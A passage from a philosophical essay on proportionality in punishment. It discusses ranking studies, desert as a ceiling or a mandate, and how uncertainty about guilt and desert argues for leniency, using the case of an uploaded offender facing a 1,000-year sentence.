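This approach requires people to agree on a ranking, and many legal scholars long assumed that they could not. The legal philosopher David Dolinko, whom Jones and colleagues quote, challenged his readers to rank crimes including attempted burglary, insider trading, bribing a mine-safety inspector and burning a cross on a black family's lawn. Ernest van den Haag asked whether someone who rapes and murders a victim deserves the sum of the punishments for the two crimes, or more, or less. The running case raises the same problem because the offender both tormented and killed the victim.

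Robinson and Kurzban tested the assumption in *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice* (2007). In their main study, people ranked twenty-four short descriptions of possible crimes by how much punishment, if any, the person in each one deserved. According to Orin Kerr's review for Jotwell, the descriptions included thefts, assaults, robbery, rape and several kinds of homicide, along with cases that raised self-defence, duress or insanity.

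The researchers measured the agreement with Kendall's W, a statistic that is 1 when everyone gives the same ranking and 0 when there is no agreement. They found a W of 0.95. Jones and colleagues cite a study that found the same value when people judged the brightness of groups of spots. Readers of travel magazines typically reach 0.52 when they rank eight destinations, and economists who ranked the top twenty journals in their own field reached only 0.095.

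In a further study, people ranked twelve crimes that divide public opinion, including drunk driving, drug offences, prostitution and late-term abortion, and this time their answers varied widely. Surveys in other countries give some support to the idea of a common core. Graeme Newman compared six cultures in the 1970s and found general agreement on the relative seriousness of different acts.

The 0.95 figure is impressive, but the main study's design made high agreement likely. In *Realism, Punishment, and Reform*, Robinson, Jones and Kurzban (2010) explain that they built the twenty-four descriptions only from principles they already knew to be almost unanimous, such as that injuring a person is worse than damaging property and that causing harm on purpose is worse than causing it recklessly. One description involves a clock radio stolen from a car. They write that agreement would have fallen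 if the thief had taken the ashes of the owner's father instead, because people differ about how much such ashes are worth. In *A Core of Agreement*, the critics Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010) quoted this explanation against them. The descriptions also ranged from minor thefts to killings, and people agree more easily on how to rank cases that lie far apart than on how to rank twenty respected journals.

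Even so, the study seems to show real agreement. People mostly applied the general principles to particular cases in the same way, which accepting the principles did not guarantee. Nearly everyone would agree with a community that ranked this offender's crime among the most serious.

Robinson and colleagues say that people agree on how blameworthy offenders are relative to one another, but not on the absolute punishment each deserves. Two people could rank all twenty-four cases identically even if one had in mind punishments from a small fine to ten years in prison and the other from ten years to a thousand.

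### A scale stretched by twenty-five

Suppose a country's most severe penalty is forty years in prison, which it reserves for murder. It then acquires a way to keep prisoners alive and conscious for much longer, and raises the penalty for murder to 1,000 years. To keep the ratios between sentences the same, it multiplies every other sentence by twenty-five.

| Crime | Old sentence | New sentence |
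| --- | --- | --- |
| Petty theft | 1 month | 2 years and 1 month |
| Burglary | 1 year | 25 years |
| Robbery | 4 years | 100 years |
| Rape | 12 years | 300 years |
| Murder | 40 years | 1,000 years |

The new code meets all of von Hirsch's ordinal requirements. Two burglars who commit equally serious burglaries still get the same sentence, and robbers still get less than rapists and more than burglars. A robber still serves a tenth of a murderer's term. If a burglar facing twenty-five years compares his sentence with everyone else's, he will find no unfairness in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Retributive Justice* criticizes a purely ordinal approach for implying that justice requires only rank-ordering and parity.

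Most people would think this badly wrong. They would accept the relation between burglary and robbery but say that no burglary deserves twenty-five years. That is a cardinal judgment, about one crime and one amount, and nobody can derive it from the ranking.

The spacing requirement can even lead to longer sentences. If the country raised only the penalty for murder and left rape at twelve years, a murderer would serve more than eighty times as long as a rapist instead of about three times as long. Unless murder is eighty times as serious as rape, the country would have to lower the penalty for murder again or raise the penalty for rape, and a legislature that wanted to keep its new maximum would raise the other penalties.

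An outsider could reverse this argument to challenge the community. If its members find twenty-five years for burglary abhorrent and accept that murder is forty times as serious, they cannot also accept 1,000 years for murder. One firm conviction about a minor crime would then limit the whole scale. But the argument depends on the ratio, which members can revise. Those who think a burglar deserves no more than a year can keep the thousand-year sentence by deciding that murder is a thousand times as serious, and the evidence about rankings gives no reason to prefer forty to a thousand. Lewis's own method, which compares the costs of crimes, could easily produce a ratio in the thousands for a minor burglary.

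### What a cardinal anchor must add

To limit the scale, a society must be able to justify the penalty for at least one crime without referring to the other penalties or the most severe one available. Kleinig's upper anchor does not meet this condition because it pairs the worst crime with the most severe penalty the society is prepared to use, and technology has just changed which penalties it can use. Custom does not limit the scale either. If forty years is the right penalty for murder only because people are used to it, they may become used to 1,000 years.

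An anchor also has to state the penalty in terms of what the offender undergoes. "Forty years" is not a fixed amount of punishment if prisons differ greatly or a machine can change how long a year feels. An anchor for one crime, such as theft, limits the penalty for another, such as murder, only if the society can also say roughly how many times worse the second crime is.

Lewis's forty years is an attempt at such an anchor, since it is based on comparing the victim's loss with the offender's. Bambauer and Roth (2021) propose another. They observe that American law protects large corporations that commit civil wrongs from excessive punishment more than it protects criminal defendants, and argue that criminal sentences should not be grossly disproportionate to the harm caused either. To estimate the harm, they would ask people how much time in prison they would endure to avoid being the victim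 of a given crime. If most people would accept two weeks in jail to avoid a burglary but not two months, a ten-year sentence for burglary looks grossly excessive.

The survey converts harm into prison time without first turning either into money or units of well-being. Its results also come from people's own preferences, so a community would find it hard to dismiss them as an outsider's opinion. But the survey measures only harm, not how much the offender was to blame, so it would need an adjustment like Nozick's r or Lewis's factors for control and motive.

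The survey works less well for murder. Someone with fifty years left to live cannot trade more than fifty years in prison for survival, so the human lifespan limits the answers people can give. That limit disappears where lives have no natural end. A person who expected to live for ten thousand years might well accept a thousand of them in a bearable prison to avoid being killed. The survey would then permit the sentence that the outsider hoped to rule out, although this reasoning does not extend to a thousand years of torment.

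### Lacey and Pickard's charge

Nicola Lacey, whose questions about fraud and perjury Waldron tried to answer, takes the criticism of proportionality much further in *The Chimera of Proportionality* (2015), written with the philosopher Hanna Pickard. They accept that the word has a clear formal meaning, that a crime and a penalty are in some sense morally equivalent or comparable. But they argue that this meaning does not limit punishment until people agree on what counts as equivalent or some institution enforces an answer. Desert theorists have concentrated on ordinal proportionality, where there is agreement to build on. Yet they also promise that desert will set an upper limit on punishment, and that limit depends on cardinal proportionality, which remains in dispute.

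Their evidence comes from what happened after the 1970s, when several countries returned to desert as the basis for sentencing. Reformers had grown uneasy about indefinite sentences, which ended only when experts judged that a prisoner had reformed, and they hoped that proportionate sentences would be fairer and more restrained. Punishment grew relatively little in Sweden and the other Nordic countries, but a great deal in the United States and in England and Wales. Some of the guidelines meant to make sentences consistent there also made them longer, because politicians built them around very high penalties. Countries that all claimed to punish proportionately ended up with "staggeringly different" penalties for theft, rape and manslaughter.

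This is a real example of the stretched scale, though the factor is smaller than twenty-five. It does not show that the return to desert caused the increase, and Lacey and Pickard do not think it was the only cause. They also mention trends in crime, public concern about crime, and older differences between legal traditions. But the comparison suggests that both moderate and very harsh systems can be committed to proportion, and that this commitment therefore does little to keep a country from becoming harsh.

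A retributivist can answer that disagreement about how much punishment a crime deserves does not prove that there is no right amount. People disagreed for centuries about whether slavery was wrong, and it was wrong throughout. Bennett adds that in everyday life people judge quite well whether an apology or a rebuke is excessive, and he finds it implausible that the shared standards behind these judgments would support mass imprisonment. These are fair replies to the claim that cardinal proportionality is meaningless, but they are weaker against Lacey and Pickard's practical point, because a correct amount that nobody can identify will not restrain a legislature. People may judge well enough to condemn twenty-five years for a burglary, but they have had little practice judging sentences of several centuries.

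Lacey and Pickard think that some societies have had a shared sense of what punishment fits a crime. In early modern England, courts ordered branding, whipping and hanging in public, and the connection between these penalties and the offences apparently made sense to people at the time. People accepted a rigid social hierarchy, regarded the authority to punish as partly sacred, and understood the same symbols of equivalence between crime and punishment. Thomas Jefferson still relied on such symbols in 1778, when he drafted a bill under which anyone who deliberately maimed another person would suffer the same injury. If the offender lacked that body part, the court was to maim another part that a jury considered at least as valuable.

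Modern Western societies have lost most of these conditions, and Lacey and Pickard do not want them back. They look instead to institutions and attitudes that make citizens more inclined to reconcile with one another, which they think explain the moderation of the Nordic countries better than appeals to proportion do. *Getting proportionality in perspective* similarly treats proportionality as a political idea, which depends on what people think it is for and on the democratic institutions that put it into practice.

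The community in the running case may be closer to early modern England than to modern America. Its members share a sincere belief in retribution, and they may also agree about what punishment fits the crime. If so, on Lacey and Pickard's account, proportionality would give them a definite standard, and a judge who imposed 2,000 years where everyone expected 1,000 would break a rule they all recognised. But shared standards of this kind made punishments stable in the past without making them mild. If the members agree that 1,000 years of suffering fits torture and murder, their agreement sets the limit at 1,000 years.

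## Desert as a ceiling rather than a mandate

Even if everyone in the community agrees that the offender deserves 1,000 years, they still have to decide whether that is the sentence they must impose or only the longest they may impose. Since the 1950s, many philosophers and lawyers have held that desert limits punishment but does not oblige anyone to punish. An outsider might hope to persuade the community of this view.

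### Hart's two questions

H. L. A. Hart thought that suffering is always bad, even when the sufferer is guilty. In 1959 he argued that people who ask what justifies punishment often treat two questions as one. The first is why a society should punish at all, which he called the "general justifying aim" of punishment. Hart's answer was that punishment reduces future wrongdoing. The second is whom to punish and how much, which he called "distribution". He answered that the state may punish only offenders, which sounds retributive, and many readers take him to add that it may not punish them more than they deserve.

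Hart thought these answers were independent, and he illustrated this with a law from Nazi Germany, in a passage quoted in teaching notes from Pomona College. The law forbids people to help the sick of some racial group. Breaking it is not immoral, so punishing those who do cannot give wickedness its due. Yet Hart thought a regime that also punished people who had *not* broken the law would commit a further injustice.

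Hart bases his explanation on freedom. Gardner (2008) writes in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility* that Hart counted people as guilty only if they had normal capacities to obey the law and a fair opportunity to use them. If courts punish only such people, everyone can plan a life that avoids punishment.

That is a good reason to spare the innocent, but it does little to limit sentences, because a person who knows that theft carries 1,000 years can avoid the penalty by not stealing. Hart supported limits on severity for other reasons. Nayfeld's *Sentencing* lists the principles Hart defended: maximum penalties should be in ordinal proportion, nobody should suffer inhuman or degrading punishment, courts should treat like cases alike, and judges should fit sentences to individuals without exceeding the maximum. Ordinal proportion only compares penalties with one another, so a country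 that multiplied every sentence by twenty-five would still respect it. Hart's objection to a thousand-year term would therefore have to rest on its inhumanity or on the pointlessness of the suffering.

In 1982 J. L. Mackie gave the position its usual name, negative retributivism. He held that the innocent must not be punished and that the guilty must not suffer out of proportion to their guilt. Berman finds the name misleading, because people can accept both rules without thinking that desert is ever a reason to punish. Gardner says much the same of Hart's rule, under which guilt removes an objection to punishing someone but gives no reason to punish them.

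Gardner thinks this leaves Hart's defence of punishment incomplete. To punish people is to make them suffer *for* a wrong, so the wrong has to be among the punisher's reasons. The only reason Hart accepted was to prevent future wrongs, and a practice based on that reason alone would treat the guilty and the innocent differently without really being punishment. Gardner would add a modest retributive reason to Hart's theory. He suspects that this reason could justify some minor punishments on its own, but that most punishments, and certainly most legal ones, also need good consequences.

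### A range instead of a figure

The legal scholar Norval Morris developed the idea of a limit into a sentencing method that other writers call limiting retributivism. He doubted that anyone could say exactly what a crime deserves, but thought people could recognise sentences that were plainly too lenient or too harsh. He thought a judge should choose a sentence between those extremes on other grounds, such as how dangerous the offender is.

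If the range for murder is fifteen to forty years and the range for robbery is two to eighteen, a judge could give eighteen years to a robber who seems likely to rob again and fifteen to a murderer who seems harmless. Metz and Metz (2022) report in *How Much Punishment Is Deserved?* that Andrew von Hirsch objected to this result because the lesser crime receives the greater penalty.

In *The A.L.I.'s Proposed Distributive Principle of 'Limiting Retributivism'*, Paul Robinson (2003) argues that desert is much more exact than Morris supposed. He starts from the rule that a more blameworthy offender should receive more punishment than a less blameworthy one. People can distinguish many degrees of blameworthiness, but a liberal democracy should be willing to use only a limited range of punishments, so a court has to confine each case to a narrow band within that range. If the maximum sentence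 is forty years and there are forty evenly spaced degrees of blame, each degree gets a band one year wide.

Robinson's argument is a good reply to Morris, but it sets the maximum sentence by what a liberal democracy should be willing to inflict, which is a political judgment rather than a judgment about desert. If the maximum rose to 1,000 years, the same forty degrees would each get a band of twenty-five years, and the worst crimes would receive between 975 and 1,000 years. The argument makes desert precise once somebody has fixed the maximum, but it gives the community no reason to lower that maximum.

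Experience with desert as a limit has not been encouraging. In the early 2000s the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts model legislation, proposed a sentencing code that would forbid punishment beyond what offenders deserve. Supporters of such limits hoped to reverse thirty years of lengthening sentences. In *Desert, Democracy, and Sentencing Reform*, Ristroph (2006) replied that ideas of desert are very flexible. Critics called long terms for repeat offenders and harsher treatment of juveniles undeserved, but many others defended them as exactly what the offenders deserved. She adds that racial bias, fear and disgust can influence a judgment of desert unnoticed, because the result looks like an ordinary moral conclusion.

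A court can also fail to apply desert as a ceiling by treating a good purpose as enough to justify a punishment. Lee (2024) gives an example from American constitutional law in *Proportionalities*. Under the Supreme Court's leading opinion in *Coker v. Georgia* (1977), a punishment is excessive if it serves no acceptable goal or is grossly out of proportion to the crime, so a lawful punishment has to pass both tests. In *Ewing v. California* (2003), the Court upheld a sentence of twenty-five years to life for a man with a criminal record who had stolen three golf clubs. The leading opinion said it was enough that the state could reasonably expect the sentence to advance its goals. Lee considers this a logical error, because serving a goal satisfies only one of the two tests.

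Lee discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Marah Stith McLeod that judges state on the record the most an offender deserves before they consider deterrence or public safety. A judge in *Ewing* would have had to say what the theft itself deserved. The procedure would probably restrain a judge who has let other purposes inflate a sentence, but it would not restrain the community in the running case, which would record 1,000 years as the deserved maximum.

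### Berman's argument for a ceiling

"Proportionate" seems to exclude both too much and too little punishment, so a defender of the ceiling has to explain why only excess counts. Berman thinks the content of proportionality depends on the wider theory of punishment it belongs to, and he denies that it is a basic moral truth. In the theory he favours, which he believes most current philosophers of criminal law share in some form, the state may punish for several ends, including safety, social stability and perhaps desert, but only within limits set by the offender's responsibility. The purpose of a proportionality rule is to limit how far the state may go against one person in pursuit of those ends. A lenient sentence does not go too far against anyone, so it cannot break this rule.

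A positive retributivist might accept this and still want a matching rule against leniency. But most retributivists of Berman's kind object much less to leniency than to excessive punishment. He therefore thinks it clearer to recognise a ceiling that they share with people who reject retribution, and to treat their further reason for punishing separately.

He bases the ceiling on humanity. He thinks the limit can be absolute because wrongdoers keep some protection against being used for other people's benefit, and because what the state owes one person does not depend on how it has treated others.

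The argument works well for someone who already thinks punishment has several purposes. It is weaker against Reiman and Levy, who believe that a trivial sentence wrongs the victim, because they can say that proportionality protects victims too. In the running case, if the community gave up its floor, its ceiling would stay where it was. Members could then stop short of 1,000 years without feeling that they had failed in a duty, but Berman's argument for a ceiling would not require them to.

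### Walen's objection

In the 2020 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on retributive justice, Alec Walen argues in four steps that negative retributivism, as people usually state it, contradicts itself.

1. Nobody may punish wrongdoers more than they deserve.
2. If desert sets this limit, then wrongdoers deserve punishment up to the limit.
3. There is a reason to give people what they deserve.
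4. So there is a reason to punish wrongdoers up to the limit.

Negative retributivists hold that desert limits how much an offender may be punished but gives no reason to punish him. A judge who holds this view might say that a burglar who deserves one year must serve no more than that, and that his desert is no reason to make him serve any of it. But if he deserves a year, there seems to be some reason for him to serve it.

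One response questions the third step. The legal philosopher David Dolinko imagined a father leaving nearly everything to a worthless son and a pittance to a loving one. The loving son may deserve half the estate, but nobody may take money from his brother to give it to him. So desert does not by itself entitle other people to act. Walen answers that this example concerns what outcome would be good, whereas a wrongdoer's desert presupposes that he has lost his right not to be punished. The example also gives negative retributivists less than they need. Most people would still think it a pity that the loving son got so little, which suggests that there is a reason for him to have more, even though nobody may act on it.

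Another response is to stop using the word "deserve". Berman separates deserving a bad outcome, which gives others a reason to bring it about, from being blameworthy, which only removes a protection against blame. A sentry who falls asleep on duty is at fault, so others may reasonably blame him. But if he had proper concern for everyone, Berman thinks he does not deserve anything bad. A limit based only on losing a protection gives others no reason to impose the maximum it allows.

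Walen's own repair similarly lets negative retributivists state the limit in terms of forfeiture rather than desert. Someone who gives up a reserved seat on a train loses the right to complain if another passenger takes it, but nobody has a duty to sit there. In the same way, the burglar has no right to complain about a year in prison, but the state still needs some other reason to put him there.

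### What a wrongdoer forfeits

The repair removes the contradiction but does not settle how much a wrongdoer forfeits. In self-defence, the threat helps determine the amount. In Lee's example, someone who tries to kill another person loses the right not to be killed, while someone who tries to tickle another person against their will loses only the right not to be pushed away. Defensive force must also be necessary, so if the victim of an attempted murder could escape by breaking the attacker's arm, it may be wrong to kill him. But a court passes sentence after the attack is over, so it needs another way to measure what the offender has forfeited.

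Walen suspects that without desert, the permissible penalty would have little to do with the crime. A state would probably look for a fair balance between a person's claim not to bear a penalty and its own claim to protect the public. Suppose many households secretly pour small amounts of a chemical into a river and together ruin the water supply. Each household does something fairly minor, but because the harm is great and offenders are hard to catch, a fair balance might allow a severe penalty. A murder committed in circumstances that could never recur might call for a much lighter one. Defenders of forfeiture can insist that people who commit graver wrongs forfeit more, but Walen thinks they then assume a connection between gravity and punishment that desert naturally explains and forfeiture does not.

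He is right that forfeiture does not explain the connection. It is less clear that desert explains it, since many retributivists also treat it as obvious that worse crimes deserve more punishment. A forfeiture theorist could start from the same assumption, but would then sound more and more like a retributivist.

For an uploaded offender, the choice makes a large practical difference. A community that can pause a mind can protect itself without making the offender suffer, so a strict requirement of necessity would rule out nearly all of the 1,000 years as a means of preventing the offender from doing further harm. But the balance might permit the sentence as a deterrent if the threat of it prevented many murders among millions of uploaded minds. It might also permit a longer sentence if that threat prevented more murders, because the gravity of this offender's crime would no longer limit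 the punishment.

### Moore's mandate

The American legal philosopher Michael Moore defends the duty to punish that negative retributivists reject. He holds that an offender's desert is enough to justify punishment. The essay *The Intrinsic Good of Justice* quotes his claim that punishing the guilty "achieves something good", which is justice itself. He can count deterrence as a benefit that helps offset the costs of a prison system, but not as the justification for punishing a particular person.

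Moore relies partly on cases like the rapist on the tropical island, but his most interesting argument starts from how people would judge themselves. He imagines that he has committed a horrible violent crime, and hopes that he would "feel guilty unto death" and welcome his punishment. He thinks it would then be elitist and condescending to refuse to judge other offenders by the same standard. Self-judgment is less open to the suspicion, held by critics since Nietzsche, that retributive feelings come from envy, fear or cruelty towards others.

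Walen raises several doubts about Moore's argument. People may demand things of themselves that others have no right to demand of them, and someone who has never done anything terrible may misjudge how it would feel. Even if guilt is the right response, it might be enough without punishment. The argument also gives little guidance on how much punishment is deserved. A remorseful murderer might feel that no punishment could be enough, so a community that based its punishments on remorse could end up with no limit on them.

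Moore's theory nevertheless forbids excess because, as in Nozick's account, there is no reason to punish beyond the deserved amount. Moore therefore needs no separate rule against excess, unlike a follower of Hart, who has a reason to add years that would deter others. Accepting the ceiling does not require rejecting the mandate, so the outsider can appeal to a limit without first persuading the community that desert is no reason to punish.

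In practice, people also make exceptions to the mandate more readily than to the ceiling. In 2003 the US Attorney General, John Ashcroft, told federal prosecutors to pursue the most serious charges they could readily prove and to limit plea bargains. Cahill, in *Retributive Justice in the Real World*, reports that the policy had little effect, because prosecutors with limited money and evidence have to give up some deserved punishment to secure the rest. According to Walen, most retributivists accept such trades and would let one guilty person go to punish two others who were equally guilty.

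Cahill prefers a version of retributivism that aims to maximise deserved punishment overall. That is sensible advice for a busy prosecutor, but applying it to excessive punishment weakens the ceiling that desert places on punishment. If punishing people more than they deserve is just another failure to minimise, a state could overpunish one offender to give several others exactly what they deserve.

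### Kagan's graphs

Shelly Kagan illustrates this problem with graphs in *The Geometry of Desert* (2012). The horizontal axis measures how well a person's life goes, and the vertical axis measures how good it is, in terms of desert, that it goes that well. The line peaks at the level the person deserves and falls on both sides. A kind person's peak is at a happy life, while a very wicked person's peak, if retributivists are right, is below zero, at a life of suffering. As Metz and Metz point out, Kagan's concern is what people deserve for their whole lives, but the same shape can represent a single criminal sentence.

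Suppose a crime deserves forty years in prison, and each year above or below that makes the outcome one point worse. Releasing the offender immediately would make the outcome forty points worse, as would a sentence of eighty years, but a sentence of 1,000 years would make it 960 points worse. Even when a year too many counts the same as a year too few, the thousand-year sentence is twenty-four times as bad as no punishment. A court can fall short of the deserved sentence by no more than its full length, but once technology has removed the natural limit on lifespan, the court can exceed that sentence by any amount.

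The contrast grows if the graph falls more steeply for excessive sentences than for lenient ones. At three points for every extra year, a sentence of 1,000 years loses 2,880 points, and any sentence longer than about fifty-three years is worse than letting the offender go. Walen gives a reason to draw the graph this way. Excessive punishment wrongs the offender in much the same way as punishing an innocent person does, though perhaps not quite as much, while a lenient sentence does not clearly wrong anyone in particular.

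Kagan also discusses an idea that points the other way, which he calls "bell motion" because the peak tilts like a swinging bell. As people become more vicious, it matters more that they not have better lives than they deserve, and less that they not have worse ones. A torturer's graph would therefore fall more steeply on the side of leniency. Many people probably share this view, since few would be troubled by a torturer who served a year too long. The community could therefore accept Kagan's graphs and still prefer to err towards severity, though if the slopes were equal or nearly equal, it would have to be fairly sure that the peak was near 1,000 years.

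Even a steep slope does not prohibit overpunishment. If each extra year loses three points, a state would improve matters by overpunishing one person by a year when this prevented four years of leniency elsewhere. Retributivists can forbid this only with a vertical drop at the peak or a separate rule against going past it. The community already accepts such a rule, but it takes effect only at the point where its members place the peak.

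### Mercy and parsimony

Retributivists can also punish less than the limit allows. A judge who shows mercy gives an offender less punishment than he deserves, out of concern for him. Mercy makes most sense for positive retributivists, because they believe desert is a reason to punish, and a merciful judge chooses not to act on that reason fully. Negative retributivists treat desert only as a limit, so they set aside no reason to punish when they shorten a sentence that would not have prevented any crime.

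Hegel and, more recently, the philosopher Herbert Morris wrote that wrongdoers have a right to be punished. Walen takes them to mean that wrongdoers have a right to be treated as responsible people and not as sick or dangerous animals. He does not think this right forbids mercy, since it would be ludicrous to say that a pardon wrongs the person who receives it. Jeffrie Murphy, who spent years defending retributivism, later wondered whether it would have appealed to him so much if he had been a kinder and less angry person.

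The community could be merciful without changing its beliefs about desert. But people usually think of mercy as a gift that the offender has no right to demand. So an outsider could ask the community to shorten the sentence out of mercy, but could not accuse it of inconsistency for refusing.

Parsimony is the principle that a court should impose the least severe punishment that achieves its purpose. Norval Morris thought judges should follow it within the range that desert allows. Gardner offers a version that may appeal to retributivists who think punishment expresses blame. In this version, a court can express blame by denouncing an offender in strong language, and it needs weighty further reasons to express it by making him suffer.

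Punishment has other drawbacks. Walen notes that American states spent more than $51 billion on corrections in 2015, and that courts convict innocent people, officials abuse their powers and prisoners' families lose support. He finds it implausible that desert alone could justify all this. Some of these drawbacks would be smaller in the running case. For instance, the offender would experience 1,000 years, but his or her children would be without their parent only until evening.

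The remaining consideration is the offender's own suffering. Hart counts this suffering against a punishment, so he would require every additional year to prevent enough harm to justify it. Moore does not count suffering that the offender deserves. Parsimony is therefore a demanding limit for negative retributivists and a fairly weak one for the community in the running case, which punishes to give the offender the full amount deserved.

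### Half to three-quarters

Thaddeus and Mika'il Metz propose that offenders deserve less than the proportionate penalty. On what they call the lower range view, a court works out that penalty and then imposes between half and three-quarters of it. If murder rates 2,000 units on some scale of punishment, the murderer deserves between 1,000 and 1,500. The judge chooses a point in the range by considering people who have done nothing wrong, such as the offender's family, and not the need to control crime.

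They argue that this matches how people think about good deeds. Few would insist that someone who rescued five people from a fire must receive a quarter more reward than someone who rescued four. They also want to avoid penalties that are barbaric, and penalties that no court could carry out because the offender would die too soon. (Neither of them is a desert theorist, but they think these changes would make the theory more attractive.)

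It is hard to see why the discount should be a quarter to a half rather than a tenth or nine-tenths. The ranges for different crimes can also overlap, which was von Hirsch's objection to Norval Morris's view. An offender whose crime rates 1,500 units would receive between 750 and 1,125, which could be more than a murderer at the bottom of the murder range receives. Taking a fraction of a sentence is also an adequate limit only if the original figure was reasonable. If 1,000 years is proportionate, the offender in the running case would still serve between 500 and 750.

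Metz and Metz recognize that a monstrous penalty can still be monstrous after it is halved, and they offer an asymptotic view for such cases. Penalties rise in proportion to seriousness up to a point, after which each increase in seriousness adds less to the penalty. In their example, a serious assault receives 1,000 units, torture 1,200 and murder 1,375. If each later increase were also one-eighth smaller than the one before, the penalty would approach 2,600 units but never reach it, however serious the crime.

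The asymptotic view would set a real cap, but Kagan rejected a similar principle for vice because he thought it implausible that enormous increases in wickedness would eventually make almost no difference to what a person deserves. The reply that courts cannot carry out proportionate penalties for the very worst crimes works today, but uploading and life extension would weaken it. Defenders of the view would then have to rely on the claim that such penalties are barbaric, which a community that considers a 1,000-year sentence just may not accept.

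### Whether the limits belong to retribution

Vincent Geeraets (2021) suspects that none of this moderation comes from retribution. In *The Enduring Pertinence of the Basic Principle of Retribution*, he describes retribution as the simple idea that an evil calls for a response of equal force. Children grasp it quickly, and it underlies revenge as much as legal punishment. In his account, people make criminal law fair and humane by restricting this idea for other reasons. They soften an eye for an eye because the law should stand against cruelty. They require a guilty mind because this lets individuals control their own lives, which is close to Hart's argument about freedom.

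One way to test the claim is to imagine a person who cares only about retribution. This person would have no interest in parsimony and probably none in mercy. The requirement of a guilty mind is harder to classify. If retribution only returns harm for harm, as in Geeraets's account, the requirement comes from outside retribution. But most modern retributivists, including the members of this community, want to punish people for what they *culpably* did, so they could not punish a sleepwalker without abandoning their reason for punishing.

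The ban on excessive punishment passes the test on either account. Geeraets accepts that a retributive response should not exceed the gravity of the offence, and he treats this as the only restriction that comes from retribution itself. So he is right that most of the restraint in modern criminal law comes from outside retribution, but wrong if he means that retribution sets no limit of its own. He also warns that this limit can still permit very harsh treatment, which is especially true for the worst crimes.

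Berman instead derives his ceiling from humanity, and he expects people who reject retribution to accept it too. A community could hold both kinds of limit at once. The retributive limit depends on how grave its members think the crime is, and in this case it is 1,000 years. The limit based on humanity could be much lower, provided the members agree that even this offender keeps some protection that no crime can take away.

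## Doubt about guilt and desert as a reason for restraint

The community in the running case has set its limit at 1,000 years, but some members may suspect that the offender deserves only 400 years, or 40. The community may also have convicted the wrong person. A retributivist who has such doubts, and who thinks it worse to punish too much than too little, has a reason to choose a sentence below their best estimate of what the offender deserves.

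Most people who hold criminal trials treat punishing too much as a worse error than punishing too little. In Daily Philosophy's *Retributivism and Uncertainty*, Sofia Jeppsson points out that if the two errors were equally bad, courts should convict anyone who seemed even slightly more likely guilty than innocent, which would be a nightmare. Many countries instead require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which legal scholars often put at 90 or 95 per cent confidence.

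Requiring 90 or 95 per cent certainty of guilt before convicting implies a view about how much worse it is to punish an innocent person than to spare a guilty one. If a court is 95 per cent sure of someone's guilt, convicting carries a 5 per cent chance of punishing an innocent person, and acquitting carries a 95 per cent chance of sparing a guilty one. The court should be indifferent between the verdicts only if the first error is nineteen times as bad as the second, or nine times as bad if it is 90 per cent sure. So a community that demands this much proof of guilt can't easily maintain that a sentence a year too long is no worse than one a year too short.

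### Three possible terms

Suppose a judge is sure that an offender is guilty but unsure what the crime deserves. The judge thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the deserved term is ten years, a 50 per cent chance that it is twenty and a 25 per cent chance that it is forty. Each year short of the deserved term counts as a loss of one point, and each year beyond it as a loss of four. The expected loss of a sentence is the average of its three possible losses, weighted by their probabilities.

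| Sentence | Loss if 10 years deserved | Loss if 20 deserved | Loss if 40 deserved | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 0 | 10 | 30 | 12.5 |
| 20 years | 40 | 0 | 20 | 15 |
| 40 years | 120 | 80 | 0 | 70 |

The best sentence is ten years, although the judge thinks it is probably too short. An eleventh year has a 25 per cent chance of adding four points and a 75 per cent chance of removing one, so on average it adds one point and removes only 0.75. A sentence below ten years would also be worse, because the judge is sure that the offender deserves at least ten. If excess counted only twice as heavily as leniency, twenty years would be best.

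In general, the judge should keep adding years as long as the chance that the offender has already served enough is below 1/(1 + k), where k is the weight on excess punishment. This threshold is 20 per cent when k is four and 5 per cent when k is nineteen. At 5 per cent, the judge would need to be 95 per cent sure that each further year was deserved, just as the court had to be 95 per cent sure of guilt. The philosopher Patrick Tomlin has defended a similar standard, under which courts should punish only as far as they are sure beyond reasonable doubt that they are not overpunishing.

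The same calculation can greatly reduce the community's sentence. Suppose its members give a 10 per cent chance that the deserved sentence is forty years, 30 per cent that it is 400 and 60 per cent that it is 1,000. Counting an excess year as four times as bad as a missing one leads to a sentence of 400 years, and counting it as nineteen times as bad leads to one of forty. To stay at 1,000, they would have to count it as less than one and a half times as bad. They could fairly say that nineteen is too high, because overpunishing a murderer may be less bad than punishing someone innocent. It is harder to see how they could go below one and a half and still claim to think excess much worse than leniency.

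### Whether any punishment is safe

In 2011 Greg Roebuck and David Wood extended this kind of caution to all punishment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that anyone who punishes must show that the punishment is not disproportionately large, which requires an anchor for the penalty scale. They considered anchoring the scale in its most severe penalty, in both its ends, in any two penalties, or in just one, and also judging the scale as a whole. They concluded that nobody can show even the mildest hard treatment to be within the limit. So if proportionality forbids excess, retributivists have to give up punishment, though they could still condemn offenders in words.

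According to the encyclopedia, this argument assumes a true deserved amount that any actual penalty might exceed. More plausibly, rough anchors leave a range of acceptable penalties, and a legislature unsure of its scale should keep to the lower end. Duus-Otterström (2013), in *Why Retributivists Should Endorse Leniency in Punishment*, defends leniency on retributivist grounds, arguing that retributivists should consider overpunishment worse than underpunishment and that overpunishment becomes more likely as penalties become more severe.

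This is a good answer for most retributivists. Roebuck and Wood in effect give excess an infinite weight, so that the slightest chance that an offender deserves no hard treatment rules out imposing any. Someone who believes that justice suffers a real loss when a murderer goes unpunished has no reason to accept that weight. Their argument is harder to resist for someone who holds only a ceiling principle, who sees no loss of justice in leniency and so has to justify the risk of excess by public safety or some other good. Duus-Otterström's advice also depends on where people think the range lies. If the community considers anything from 800 to 1,500 years acceptable, the lower end is still 800 years.

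*Lowering the Boom* (Yost 2021) argues for leniency without assuming that punishing too much is worse than punishing too little. It starts from the liberal principle that a state must pursue its aims by the least invasive means, which is much like parsimony. In Yost's example, a judge sentencing someone for aggravated battery has 50 per cent confidence in a term of two years and nine months, 25 per cent in one three months shorter and 15 per cent in one three months longer. The judge probably can't tell whether two years and eight months would fit the crime worse than two years and nine months. A judge who can't tell must choose the shorter term, and may then have to ask the same question about two years and seven months.

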